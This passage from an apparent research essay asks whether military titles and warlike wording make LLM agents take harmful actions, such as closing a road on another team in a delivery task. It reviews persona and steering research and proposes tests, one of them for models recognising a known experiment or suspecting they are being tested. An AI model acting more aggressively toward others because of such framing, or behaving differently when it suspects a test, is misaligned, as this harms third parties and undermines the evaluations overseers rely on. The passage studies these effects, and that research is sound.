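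These results may be specific to one small model. Another, Ministral 3 14B, went along with 27% of neutral requests and between 13% and 33% of those with other wordings. The differences were not significant, but with only five runs per wording, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Characters and the trained assistant

A model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer and character, including soldiers, poets and villains. On one view, a prompt selects which of them the model will play. "You are the commander" would then make an agent act as commanders do in its training text. However, developers train models to play one character, a helpful assistant, and a prompt might not easily replace it.

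In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles. They asked each model the same 240 questions in every role, averaged its internal activity for each role, and calculated the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants, and the ordinary assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end.

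Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant. Steering a model slightly away from the assistant made it more likely to fully adopt a role, and steering it further often produced mystical or theatrical language. The main directions were nearly the same in the version of Gemma without assistant training, so Gemma had probably learned them from ordinary text.

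The results also support the objection that a model keeps its assistant identity when given a role. Without steering, a model told to be a lawyer typically gave legal help but still described itself as a language model. An agent called a commander might similarly remain an assistant that helps with command. This would fit the conquest game, where military personas made little difference to the decisions models made directly.

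Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. Models drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature. They stayed close to it during coding and other well-defined tasks. A delivery task seems more like these tasks, so a military title may have less effect there than in a long, dramatic war game. This is a guess, because the measurements came from conversations, not from agents choosing actions with tools.

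A soldier's identity usually comes from training, comrades and memories, while a model given a soldier's role has only the prompt and what it learned about soldiers. If it acts out the role, it may behave more like soldiers in films and novels than like real ones.

### Telling five explanations apart

If martial wording made the delivery agent close the road more often, at least five explanations could account for it. Each predicts a result that the simplest versions of the others do not.

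| Explanation | Why the wording would matter | Result that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Words about war make related words more probable | With a warlike name for the message tool and a bland one for closing the road, martial wording increases messages |
| Inference about the developer | The wording suggests that the developer wants forceful action | The effect disappears if the prompt says software chose the wording at random |
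| Enactment of a character | The model acts as commanders do in its training text | The effect disappears if the prompt calls an absent colleague the commander, and the agent a coordinator |
| Emotion-like state | The wording strengthens activity related to desperation or anger | Steering towards calm removes the effect, but a random change of the same size does not |
| Recognition of a known experiment | The model reproduces a result it has read about | The effect appears with published materials but not with new ones that mean the same |

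The test for association requires a choice in which the action with the more warlike name is the less harmful one. An angry agent, or one playing a ruthless commander, should still prefer the action that hurts the other team, whatever its name. Association here means something narrower than the general influence of earlier text on later text, which is present in everything a model does.

Stating in the prompt that software chose the wording removes a clue about the developer's wishes but leaves the title and the warlike words in place. Giving the title to a colleague instead of the model also keeps the warlike words, and the prompt still suggests that the company likes military language. An emotion-like effect could also survive this second change, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors applied to every character in a text.

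Steering towards calm could mislead an experimenter by stopping road closures altogether. If the rates under civilian and martial wording both fell to zero, the difference between them would disappear regardless of its cause. The steering should be weak enough to leave the civilian rate near its usual 12%.

A model may realise that somebody is testing it without recognising the particular experiment or knowing what result to expect. To check whether models recognised the experiments, Cai and colleagues removed items that the original research papers mentioned, and generally found the same patterns. Margolin's agent never mentioned the lawsuit, a court or any year after 2013 in more than 120,000 replies. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it.

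Several explanations could be true at once. Sofroniew and colleagues regard the emotion vectors as part of how a model represents characters, so an agent playing a commander under attack might also have more activity along the "desperate" vector. In that case, moving the title would reduce the effect, and so would steering towards calm. An experimenter should therefore run all five tests on the same agent instead of stopping at the first one that succeeds.

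### What carries over from people

The best argument for expecting models to show the same effects as people is that they learn from human writing, which records how people react to threats, insults and weapons. Some of the resemblance between models and people goes beyond style. *Strong Prediction* compared ways of explaining the N400, an electrical response in the brain to words. How improbable a word was according to GPT-3 explained the response better than the word's similarity to its context did, so people and models may share some reliance on prediction. ChatGPT also reproduced the human pattern in ten of the 12 experiments by Cai and colleagues.

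Similar behaviour can still have different causes. Margolin's agent responded more to losses than to gains, as prospect theory predicts for people, who tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent valued losses that way, and adding a loss state made it refuse. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If martial wording acts as a hint about the developer's wishes, stating those wishes plainly should be enough, but doing so might have little effect on an emotion-like state. Inferences from models to people are just as uncertain. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment on the emotion experiments, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

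A weak human finding makes prediction harder still. Suppose there is a 40% chance that weapons really make people act more aggressively. Suppose also that a similar effect in an agent has a 50% chance of existing if the human effect is real and a 30% chance if it is not. The overall chance for the agent is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

Raising confidence in the human effect from 40% to 90% would raise confidence in the agent effect only to 48%. With these invented numbers, settling the long dispute about people would leave most of the uncertainty about agents.

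The failed human replications are no better evidence that agents are safe from such effects. Models learn from what people write, including false beliefs about how people behave and stories in which characters with weapons use them, so a model could show a weapons effect that people do not. Human research is more useful for choosing which conditions to vary, such as whether the agent has been provoked or suspects a test, than for predicting the results.
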